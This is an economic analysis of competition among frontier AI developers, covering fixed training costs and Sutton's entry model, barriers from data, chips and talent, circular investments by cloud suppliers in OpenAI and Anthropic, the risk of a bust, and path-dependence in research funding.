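A developer has to pay to build a frontier model before it can sell anything, and that cost is about the same whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. Each extra user adds comparatively little, so the developers with the most users have the lowest average costs, which economists call an economy of scale. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) makes this central to its account of the AI market and divides the cost of a model into three parts.

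Pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, is a large fixed cost. Fine-tuning adds a smaller fixed cost for each application. Each answer the model then generates costs little. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens for text generated by GPT-4o, which was probably close to what the text cost to produce.

Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and $2 per million tokens to run. A company that sells 1,000 trillion tokens has to recover $5 of development cost on every million, so its average cost is $7. A company that sells ten times as many has to recover only 50 cents, for an average of $2.50. The larger company could charge $4 and make a good profit while the smaller one went bankrupt.

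The same model can also edit a letter, check computer code or plan a holiday. A developer can therefore sell one model to ten industries, which gives it a further advantage over a company that sells to only one.

### What it costs to enter

Epoch AI estimated that the compute to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. According to Korinek and Vipra, spending on compute for frontier models had been growing about 3.1-fold a year for 15 years. If that continued, a similar training run in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion, and the first trillion-dollar run would come in about 2031. Developers now publish too little about their newest models for outsiders to check this extrapolation properly.

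Such estimates usually cover only the final training run. A developer also pays for trial runs, data and staff, so the cost of running a whole laboratory is a better guide for a newcomer. OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion works out at roughly $10,000 for each H100-equivalent the company was using at the end of 2025. At that price, renting the compute used by SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers that Epoch AI examined, would cost about $6 billion a year.

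Some of that compute serves paying customers, so not all of it is a cost of entry. But a newcomer that had to spend $6 billion a year for three or four years before it earned much would need $18 billion to $24 billion.

### How many firms can a market hold?

A simple model from the economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (2007, first published in 1991) gives a rough answer. It treats competition as a two-stage game. Companies first decide whether to pay an entry cost, F, which they can't get back. The N companies that enter then compete for customers who spend a total of S.

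In the second stage, each company chooses how much to supply, and the price settles at the level where customers buy all of it. If total supply is Q, the price is S/Q, and a company that supplies q earns Sq/Q. Supplying one more unit adds S(Q − q)/Q² to its revenue, which is less than the price because the extra supply also lowers the price of everything the company already sells. When all N companies supply the same amount, this added revenue equals the price multiplied by (1 − 1/N).

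Each company expands until the revenue from one more unit equals the cost of running the model to produce it. With N companies, the profit margin is then 1/N of the price, or 50 percent with two companies and 25 percent with four. If the companies' total revenue is S, each receives S/N, so its profit before the entry cost is S/N multiplied by 1/N, or S/N².

New companies keep entering as long as this profit covers F. Entry stops when S/N² equals F, so the market holds about √(S/F) companies.

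Suppose that, over some period, customers will spend $400 billion on frontier models and each company must spend $25 billion to enter the market. S/F is 16, so there is room for four companies. Each has revenue of $100 billion and a profit of $25 billion, which repays its entry cost. If a fifth company entered, each would make a profit of $16 billion, $9 billion less than its entry cost. Four equal companies have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,500, well above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, even though none of them has done anything to keep rivals out.

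Because of the square root, the market has to quadruple in size to support twice as many companies. The exact formula depends on Sutton's assumptions, but the general logic holds without them. *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (Polo, 2016) reviews a wide range of models, and in all of them profit per company falls as the number of companies rises.

So far the entry cost (F) has been held fixed while the market (S) grew. But in some industries, companies can win customers by spending more on quality or advertising. Sutton's more important point is that a bigger market makes this spending more worthwhile, so companies raise it. If S grows to $1.6 trillion and the leaders respond by spending $100 billion each, S/F is still 16 and there is still room for only four firms.

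Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Large markets could support many small producers when companies advertised little, but even the largest markets stayed fairly concentrated when companies advertised heavily.

Training compute plays a similar role in AI to advertising in the food industry. Korinek and Vipra argue that rising training costs are quickly reducing the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, which creates "a growing force towards natural monopoly". But the market is growing too, and they don't know whether costs or expected profits will grow faster, so it is unclear whether Sutton's ratio of market size to fixed cost (S/F) is rising or falling.

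### How well the model fits AI

AI developers spend heavily before they earn anything, and they raise their spending to stay ahead. The assumption that companies compete by choosing how much to produce is more reasonable than it looks, because developers have to arrange chips and electricity well in advance and can't serve more customers than their chips allow.

Only part of the entry cost is clearly lost for good. A company can't recover what it spent training an outdated model, but it can rent out its data centre, as SpaceX did when it rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Developers also have to spend again on each generation of models to stay in the market.

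Sutton's simple version also assumes that all the companies are equal and sell the same thing. Polo defends the assumption of equal companies by arguing that barriers to the best technology tend to disappear in the long run, but this defense is weak in a market where a few months' lead matters. Customers also don't treat all models as the same. They pay roughly six to ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. Differences between products weaken price competition, which leaves room for more companies.

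Price competition could also be much tougher than Sutton's formula assumes. If models were identical and chips plentiful, rivals would undercut each other until the price fell to the cost of running the model. No company would recover the entry cost, and in the long run only one could survive. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this kind of competition in late 2024, when many observers believed prices barely covered running costs.

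Several developers can survive for a while at such prices if their investors expect large profits later. Korinek and Vipra compare this to the early years of the big internet platforms, when many companies entered, lost money for years and then mostly disappeared. Other developers have money from elsewhere, as Meta did when it gave away its Llama models, which it could do because it made its money from advertising.

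The four companies in the example are therefore only an illustration. The model is more useful for showing why rapid growth in demand might not bring many new frontier developers than for predicting their number.

### Do data, researchers and chips keep others out?

Companies with many users have a real but probably weak advantage, because learning from users' conversations should help them improve their models and attract still more users. Korinek and Vipra say that user data is not the main source of improvement. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a company behind its rivals can even gain ground if each extra batch of data is worth much less than the one before. Google also had far more user data than OpenAI, yet the rise of language models caught it by surprise.

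A service has network effects when it becomes more valuable as more people use it. Aoki counts these effects among the important forces at every level of the AI industry, but Korinek and Vipra think they matter much less in AI than on a platform such as Facebook. Korinek and Vipra seem right about chatbots, because one person gains almost nothing directly when a neighbour joins ChatGPT.

Data for pre-training may be a bigger obstacle. By 2024, 79 percent of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collection software, while Google could train on YouTube and xAI on posts from X. A newcomer today finds less of the web open to it than OpenAI did. It can use a model to generate training data instead, but that takes more compute, which adds to the expense.

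Few researchers can build frontier models because the skills take years to acquire. These researchers want to work where there is plenty of compute and other good researchers, so a new firm has to pay them extra to move. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra suspect that rising training costs helped persuade these start-ups to give up.

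Jácome de Moura, dos Santos Junior and colleagues (2024), in *The Over-Concentration of Innovation and Firm-Specific Knowledge*, examined thousands of conference papers from 2013 to 2022 and concluded that a few companies and universities had built up knowledge that others increasingly could not imitate. Anyone can read conference papers, so they are an odd way to measure this. The study is better evidence that research and investment were correlated than that the leaders had secrets.

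There is a stronger case that access to chips is the main obstacle. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, Küsters and Kullas (2026) still call compute the most significant bottleneck, nearly two years after their first study. Google designs its own chips, and a cloud company that also builds models could favour its own lab over a rival that rents from it. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could strangle the company.

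A developer doesn't have to own chips to reach the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the highest-scoring public models, rent almost all of theirs. xAI, founded in March 2023, reached third place on a popular leaderboard within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra take xAI's rise as proof that the market is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", though few are.

### Can the leaders use their existing products?

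Google and Microsoft have put AI into email and office software that people already use. This can leave less revenue for an independent rival, though it doesn't make a model cheaper to train. In Sutton's terms, the part of the market size S that newcomers can compete for gets smaller.

The evidence from consumers is mixed. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a study of app-store data for seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, found that launches usually coincided with growth in the whole category, with little sign that the leading apps took users from each other. ChatGPT had by far the largest share, although Google could distribute Gemini through a much larger family of products. But app-store data may understate Google's advantage, because someone who uses Gemini inside Gmail does not need to install another app.

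Businesses may find it harder to leave a model provider. The consultancy Fideres, in *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, expects the cost of switching to grow as companies build their workflows and agents around a single model. This forecast is plausible, because a company can change the model behind a chatbot in an afternoon but could need months to check that a hundred automated processes still work.

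### What if AI speeds up its developer's research?

A laboratory with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. In 2024 Google said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. If the effect is strong enough, the leader might pull so far ahead that nobody can catch up. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop.

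Whether a lead in capability grows depends on how much it speeds up the developer's research. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year. If a developer's research went 1 percent faster for each point of its lead over its nearest rival, a five-point lead would bring it an extra 0.7 points in a year, which the rival could easily recover by copying some of its methods. If research went 10 percent faster for each point, the same lead would bring at least seven extra points and more than double within the year.

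The public ranking looks more like the weak version, since Anthropic's five-point lead in November 2026 lasted only about a week. But a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, so a gap between the laboratories' best internal models could widen without anyone outside noticing. Research also becomes harder as the easier improvements run out, which would weaken the loop even for a developer with a large lead.

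### How capability spreads

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), the first version of Korinek and Vipra's work, described a market that OpenAI dominated. GPT-4 had a clear technical lead, and at the end of that year OpenAI and Microsoft together had 69 percent of spending on generative AI. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that outscored the original GPT-4. The top four were so close that users could expect to prefer OpenAI's answer to fourth-placed Anthropic's only about 58 percent of the time.

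Published research made it much easier for newcomers to build frontier models. Google had published the transformer design, and other researchers had published scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more compute. A newcomer could therefore spend a large sum with some idea of what it would get. The leading laboratories have shared much less since ChatGPT came out, but their employees still know what worked and can take that knowledge elsewhere, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

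Distillation is a more direct way to catch up. A developer collects a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In 2023 a team at Stanford spent less than $600 to make a chatbot, Alpaca, from one of Meta's small models and 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. That cost excluded what Meta had spent on the original model, and Alpaca was far less capable than frontier models. Distillation also needs a better model to copy, so it helps developers catch up much more than it helps them take the lead.

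Open weights spread capability further, and in early December 2026 the best open model was 93 days behind the closed ones. A developer that had spent $4 billion on a closed model and wanted to recover the money within those 93 days would need to earn about $43 million a day above its running costs. It would normally have longer, because many customers stay after a cheaper alternative appears. But fast copying makes the investment riskier and may discourage some companies from competing at the frontier.

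The price of a given level of ability has also fallen sharply. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026), the economist Jason Furman argues that companies have to pass their gains on to users because switching is easy. He quotes an estimate that GPT-4-level performance cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022 and costs $0.40 now. The starting date can't be right, because OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023, but other figures also show very steep declines.

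Cheap access to older AI capabilities doesn't lower the cost of training a new frontier model. It may even make entry harder, because a newcomer that falls a year behind can no longer charge much for its model.

### The industry's case that competition is strong

The consultancy RBB Economics argues in CCIA's *Generative AI* (2026) that the evidence is consistent with effective competition and that governments should stay vigilant but avoid broad regulation in advance. CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, represents technology companies and has an obvious interest in that conclusion. It had campaigned two months earlier, in *AICOA Would Import the Costs of the EU’s DMA to the U.S.* (2026), against an American bill to regulate large online platforms.

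The figures that CCIA (2026) published with the report still need to be explained. The lead on a well-known coding leaderboard changed hands 13 times in 22 months. In 2025, 28 companies launched more than 90 models. Seventy-eight percent of businesses use at least two model families, and 59 percent use at least three. On one service for developers, the combined share of the three largest American developers fell from about 72 percent to 29 percent in the year to June 2026.

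These are good signs for customers, but they don't show that many companies can build frontier models. The lead could change 13 times among just three developers, and the last figure comes from a service where switching is easy.

CCIA also reports that start-ups earned about 63 percent of revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36 percent a year earlier. That is evidence of competition among companies that build products on models. Many of these start-ups pay a frontier developer for the underlying model, so their success can increase that developer's revenue.

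CCIA makes a stronger case when it rejects the idea that a small number of companies proves a lack of competition. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on bottlenecks in the supply chain, repeats a warning from the economist Carl Shapiro that concentration can rise because efficient companies win customers. Four developers can compete fiercely, but it is unclear whether they would still do so if investors stopped covering their losses and one or two of them left the market.

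### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, December 2026) sets out four scenarios based on how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. Gahntz, a Mozilla fellow writing in a personal capacity, wants policy to spread the value of AI beyond a few technology giants. The last column of the table lists facts that could favour each scenario.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | What would favour it |
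|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Training costs fall sharply and many developers catch up |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | The best models lose their price premium, but few companies can afford to train one |
| Specialized Frontiers | No | Low | Different companies lead in different fields because of data that only they have |
| Big AI | No | High | Larger training runs keep producing better models, and customers keep paying more for them |

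In late 2026, Big AI best fits the frontier, because training is expensive and customers still pay a large premium for closed models. Just behind the frontier, the market looks more like Generic AI to companies that download open models, but more like Brent Crude AI to those that have to train them. Moonshot's models, for example, are free to download but take a great deal of compute to make.

*AI Market to Split Between Premium and Low-Cost Models* (2026) reports that the brokerage Bernstein expects customers to use expensive frontier models for specialised work and cheap ones for most other tasks. Bernstein thinks that once a model is good enough for a task, price and availability will matter more than further gains in reasoning. Frontier developers would then lose much of the demand and have to recover their training costs from the specialised work that remains.

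Gahntz thinks only the Big AI scenario would justify the very high valuations of the frontier laboratories, because it is the only one in which a few of them could keep earning large profits. Companies that build applications would do better if models became cheap and interchangeable. Chip and compute suppliers would do well in all four scenarios, since even free models require computing hardware.

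## How far do AI developers and their investors depend on one another?

Several companies that sell chips or compute to frontier developers also own shares in them. The developer gets money for compute before its revenue can cover the cost, and the supplier gets a large customer and a share of any later success. People often call such deals circular, because part of the investment returns to the investor as sales.

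### How a circular deal works

Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for a tenth of a developer, which values the developer at $100 billion. Over the next year, the developer spends $8 billion on the cloud company's services and sells $3 billion of its own services to outside customers. Running the machines costs the cloud company $5 billion. At the end of the year, another investor buys a few shares at a price that values the developer at $200 billion.

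The cloud company reports $8 billion of revenue and a $3 billion profit on it. Its stake has doubled to $20 billion, so it may also report a $10 billion gain, bringing its total profit to $13 billion. But it has paid out $15 billion in cash and taken in $8 billion, so it has $7 billion less cash than when it started. The developer reports $3 billion of revenue and, if it had no other costs, a $5 billion loss.

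Only $3 billion of the money came from outside customers. Even if the developer put all of that towards its $8 billion cloud bill, the investor's money paid the other $5 billion. If outside sales reach $8 billion the following year, the developer can pay the whole bill itself, and the investment will have helped a young business through an expensive start. If sales stay at $3 billion, the developer will need new investors, and the value of the $20 billion stake will depend on finding them.

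Accounting rules treat these stakes differently. Microsoft has enough influence over OpenAI that it reports a share of OpenAI's losses. A developer can also report a loss because its share price has risen. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that an $80 billion loss in Anthropic's accounts came from revaluing notes that investors could exchange for shares. Anthropic's business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used in the first half of 2026.

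### The investors in OpenAI

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019. By October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company, and OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

OpenAI and Microsoft relaxed the terms of their partnership in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud company, although Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner and normally gets new products first. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

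Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from OpenAI's models. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed total. So Microsoft gave up its exclusive position but can still profit from renting OpenAI computing capacity, owning shares in it and receiving part of its revenue.

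Two months earlier, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI had added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, according to the news site index.vn. If both sides carry out the deal in full, Amazon's investment would equal about 36 percent of OpenAI's spending on AWS under the expanded contract.

Amazon's money was part of a $122 billion funding round in March 2026 that valued OpenAI at $852 billion, a figure Your AI Reference (2026) also gives. Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank committed $30 billion each. Together, the three investors promised up to 90 percent of the money. Their shares alone would give the round an HHI of about 2,890, equivalent to 3.5 equal funders. Funding for the round was therefore very concentrated, though less so than funding for early AI research if ARPA supplied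 80 percent of it.

Nvidia gains from OpenAI's growth even when OpenAI rents computing power from cloud companies, because they buy Nvidia's chips to serve it. SoftBank sells much less to OpenAI and depends more on the value of its stake in the company, which stood at about 11 percent at the end of 2025. In October 2025, SoftBank sold its entire holding in Nvidia for $5.8 billion, partly to pay for its AI investments.

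### Anthropic's suppliers and shareholders

Anthropic's deals are easier to examine because the company had to describe them in its S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. The table combines figures from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

| Supplier | Agreed spending | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
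|---|---:|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | After a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | After a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

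Anthropic must pay the three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion in total, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Google and Amazon signed their cloud agreements in the same months that they made new investments in Anthropic. Google bought $10.0 billion of shares in March 2026 and offered to invest up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought $5.0 billion of shares in April and offered to invest up to $15 billion more.

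If Anthropic took all of this money, it could pay about 22 percent of the minimum it owes the two companies. Customers or other investors would have to fund the rest of the promised sales. But some of Anthropic's customers are the same cloud companies. Zinner notes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon all buy its models for their own use or products.

Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic. These were due to convert into shares but did not, because conversion would have taken Amazon past its ownership limit of 12 percent. Google's limit is 14.99 percent. These limits do little to protect Anthropic from a takeover, because each investor can waive its own.

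Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, with an offer price that valued it at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*). It raised about $91.6 billion from the public offering, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). It also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. These seven companies, all part of its supply chain, provided 22 percent of the new money.

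Those seven companies received non-voting shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, while an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. The suppliers therefore have little formal control as shareholders, and any influence they have comes mainly from their contracts.

OpenAI was still private in early December 2026. It had filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June but said it "may be a while" before it went ahead (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

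### Renting from a competitor

SpaceX, which trains its own frontier models, also rents data centres to Anthropic. Their first contract, in May 2026, was for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That is $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's reported spending on all cloud compute in 2025. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

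Later contracts raised the expected cost to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects to happen in December 2026. At that rate, SpaceX would receive $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as Anthropic's entire $9.9 billion compute bill for the third quarter of 2026.

From early 2027, either side can end these agreements with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could then take back the computing capacity and use it to train its own models, leaving Anthropic three months to replace one of its largest suppliers. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would lose about $37 billion a year unless it found another customer. SpaceX has the stronger position while compute is scarce, but a glut would shift the advantage to Anthropic.

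### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two main American competition authorities, used its legal powers to obtain documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff described the partnerships in a January 2025 report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

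The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers and rights to some of the developers' revenue. Some also had a right to be consulted about decisions, a degree of control or some form of exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services.

The partners also shared technical and business information that other companies could not get. The staff worried that this might give the cloud companies an advantage, that developers would find it harder to switch suppliers, and that rivals might have less access to compute and skilled engineers. They presented these as risks to watch and did not establish that the partnerships had harmed competition.

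Exclusivity has weakened since then, most clearly in Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, but the concern about information remains. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warned investors its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and could put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's. Even without reading a developer's files, a cloud company could learn a good deal about its next model from how much compute the developer orders and when it wants delivery.

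### What a developer would lose without its main supplier

At the end of 2025, Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's computing capacity. Amazon also rented Nvidia chips to Anthropic, so it probably supplied more than half of the total, and Anthropic would have struggled to replace it quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about 58 percent of the Trainium2 capacity Amazon had installed, so Amazon would also have struggled to find another customer for so many of its own chips.

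Anthropic has since become less dependent on any one supplier. It has built software that assigns work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at several cloud companies. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks this range of suppliers gives Anthropic more room for error than smaller laboratories, but cautions that contracted capacity is different from capacity that has power and is ready to use.

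Anthropic also plans to lease its own data centres, paying $125.2 billion in rent over five years. This would make it less dependent on cloud companies but more dependent on chip companies. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and is offering up to $42 billion of financing. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described plans for a separate company to borrow roughly $36 billion, buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic. Under these plans, Broadcom would cover part of the lenders' risk if the chips lost value.

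OpenAI's main compute suppliers in 2026 are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and it has added Google and Amazon. OpenAI has not published how much each provides. These companies mostly provide it with Nvidia chips, so having five suppliers protects OpenAI much better against a dispute with one data-centre owner than against a shortage of Nvidia chips.

Nvidia depends less on OpenAI than OpenAI does on Nvidia. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI used about 13 percent of all the AI computing power Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia told its investors that one AI company, almost certainly OpenAI, had contributed "a meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue through cloud companies.

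### What the cloud companies would lose

Cloud companies report a backlog, the future revenue that customers have promised under contract. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum equals about 19 percent of the roughly $578 billion that AWS reported at the end of September 2026. OpenAI's contracts could account for up to another 24 percent if OpenAI has spent none of the $138 billion and AWS counts all of it. Together, the two developers might account for as much as 43 percent of AWS's backlog.

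Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its $625 billion commercial backlog. Oracle was probably more exposed. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of compute from Oracle, whose total backlog was then $455 billion.

These percentages overstate how much the cloud companies' current business depends on the two developers. A ten-year contract adds ten years of payments to the backlog, while a customer that pays monthly may add almost nothing. Anthropic's minimum payments to AWS average $11 billion a year, compared with AWS's revenue of about $129 billion in 2025.

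How easily the cloud companies could replace a developer also depends on why they lost it. If Anthropic failed because customers preferred OpenAI, Amazon could rent the idle machines to OpenAI or another company, and rising rental prices in 2026 suggest there would be demand for them. If customers stopped paying for AI in general, every likely replacement would be cutting back too. The cloud companies' dependence on developers is therefore modest in ordinary times and would be greatest if demand for AI collapsed.

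### Can revenue keep up with the bills?

Anthropic's customers now pay for a far larger share of its computing than they used to. In the first half of 2025, the company spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure, so investors had to cover at least half of that spending. In the first half of 2026, revenue was $16.3 billion, up 1,300 percent from a year earlier, and the company spent 55 percent of it on compute.

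Anthropic's third-quarter revenue reached $17.0 billion, more than 12 times its revenue in the same quarter of 2025. Revenue rose 47 percent from the second quarter, but compute costs rose 77 percent, increasing from 48 to 58 percent of revenue. Sales growth doesn't necessarily make a developer less dependent on investors if its costs grow faster.

Anthropic has also committed to payments over a much longer period than its customers have. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. In June, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion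 due in the year after September 2026.

Anthropic can pay for that first year. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its share sales in November added $117.6 billion before fees. Together, that is about $249.5 billion, or 3.5 times the amount due.

The years to 2030 are a harder test, because $451.6 billion of the obligations fall before the end of that year, according to EconoTimes. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $17.0 billion a quarter for those 17 quarters, it would take in $288 billion, which together with its cash makes about $538 billion. After paying for compute, it would have roughly $86 billion left.

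Staff and other costs would probably use up all of that. Mowshowitz gives an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for the third quarter. Compute took 58 percent of revenue, so other costs took about 31 percent, or $5.3 billion. At that rate, they would total about $89 billion over 17 quarters. Anthropic could therefore only just survive four years without growth. If its revenue fell by half and other costs stayed the same, it would be short by almost $150 billion.

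This rough calculation assumes that Anthropic cancels nothing, though it could easily leave the SpaceX contracts, and excludes further TPU capacity that Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans for a low-growth scenario that it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. A long period with no growth would presumably be much worse than that scenario.

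OpenAI is harder to assess because it had not published its revenue or a date for reaching a profit when it filed its papers in June. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. O'Brien quotes the analyst Nate Elliott as saying OpenAI had few other places to find the "enormous capital" it needed.

### Could a bust make the largest firms larger?

In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns that an AI bust like the collapses of the railway age would let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators acted first. After a financial panic in 1893, railways with about a quarter of America's track went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined many of them into larger systems.

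A cloud company would have an advantage over other buyers if one of its AI customers were running out of money. Suppose a developer owes the cloud company $20 billion a year, earns $12 billion a year and has $10 billion in the bank. If investors stop providing money, the developer will run out in 15 months, even without other costs. The cloud company can then offer to cancel the bill in return for the developer's models and staff. It gives up money it probably would not have received anyway, while any other buyer would have to pay the bill or move the models to another cloud.

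The research laboratories that lost ARPA's support in the 1970s had to shrink, but they were safer in one respect because they did not owe years of payments for computers they no longer needed.

Some financing would also be least reliable when developers needed it most. Google can delay part of the money it has promised Anthropic if Anthropic misses revenue targets, though Anthropic has so far exceeded them. Amazon releases its money in $5 billion instalments as the companies reach targets for computing capacity, and a bust could delay construction and therefore the payments.

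Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have mostly examined a different danger, that an AI bust would damage the rest of the economy. In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought a collapse was unlikely to cause a financial crisis because companies had paid for most of the boom from their own profits. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, along with tighter credit, could reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

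The Bank of England was more concerned about debt. Its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the largest technology companies, mostly as loans. The $36 billion chip lease is an example of such financing. Borrowing on this scale would weaken Gourinchas's reason for optimism.

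Neither institution's assessment settles whether the largest firms would buy their rivals. The largest firms would be under pressure too, since Epoch AI reports that investment already takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. They would also gain less than Morgan's railways did, because track lasts for decades and AI chips become outdated in a few years. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft have large businesses that would keep earning money if spending on AI collapsed, and a failed developer could still be worth buying for its researchers.

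Wheeler's warning is therefore more convincing for some developers than for others. Anthropic has enough cash to survive a short bust, and its founders' votes would make a hostile takeover very difficult. A smaller developer with one main cloud supplier and little cash would have few alternatives to selling itself. Microsoft's deal with Inflection showed that a large company can also absorb a developer without formally buying it, even while investors are eager to fund AI.

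## Does a dominant funder narrow what researchers study, and do the effects last?

If a bust left fewer companies paying for AI research, the remaining ones would have more say over what researchers study. Critics already complain that today's funders have too much say, as others did about ARPA, but the complaint is usually too vague to check. A testable version would claim that researchers pursue fewer approaches when one funder supplies most of the money, that they do so because of the money, and that they still pursue fewer after the funder leaves.

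Researchers can roughly count the approaches in a field, but showing that funding reduced their number is much harder, because an approach can also lose support by failing.

### How an early lead can last

The usual explanation for lasting effects comes from an economic model of rival technologies. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) considered technologies that often improve as more people adopt them, such as steam and petrol engines for early cars. Research can work similarly, because each person who joins an approach may add to its software, train students in it and review its grant proposals favourably.

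Suppose researchers enter AI one at a time and choose between symbolic programs and neural networks. Half would find symbolic programs 11 points more rewarding to work on, and the other half would find neural networks more rewarding by the same amount. Each researcher already using an approach makes it 2 points more rewarding for the next researcher.

Until one approach is six researchers ahead, everyone follows their own taste, and each arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. If symbolic programs get there first, their lead is worth 12 points, so even someone who prefers neural networks does better by joining the majority. Everyone who arrives later joins it too. From an even start, each approach has a 50 percent chance of winning.

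Now suppose a funder pays the first three researchers to work on symbolic programs and then leaves. Symbolic programs need to gain three more places to lock in, while neural networks need to gain nine. Under the lock-in rule in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, symbolic programs win 75 percent of the time.

A second funder could reverse this with a small reward if it acted soon enough. When symbolic programs are six ahead, an extra reward of just over 1 point would persuade the next researcher who likes neural networks to use them. When symbolic programs are 100 ahead, it would take more than 189 points.

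The winner need not be the better approach. Suppose symbolic programs are worth 10 points to everyone at the start and neural networks 5, but each user of symbolic programs adds 1 point to their value, while each user of neural networks adds 3. Everyone chooses symbolic programs because nobody gains by being the first to choose neural networks. Yet if the first three researchers had chosen neural networks, the fourth would have found them worth 14 points, compared with 13 for symbolic programs after three users. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the model, adds that people's expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely.

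Liebowitz and Margolis are the best-known critics of this idea. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they accept that early choices often have lasting effects, but point out that these may do no harm or turn out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen. They count a choice as a failure only if people could have known about a better option and had a feasible way to reach it. They think such cases are hard to find, partly because people who see a better option have a reason to organise a switch.

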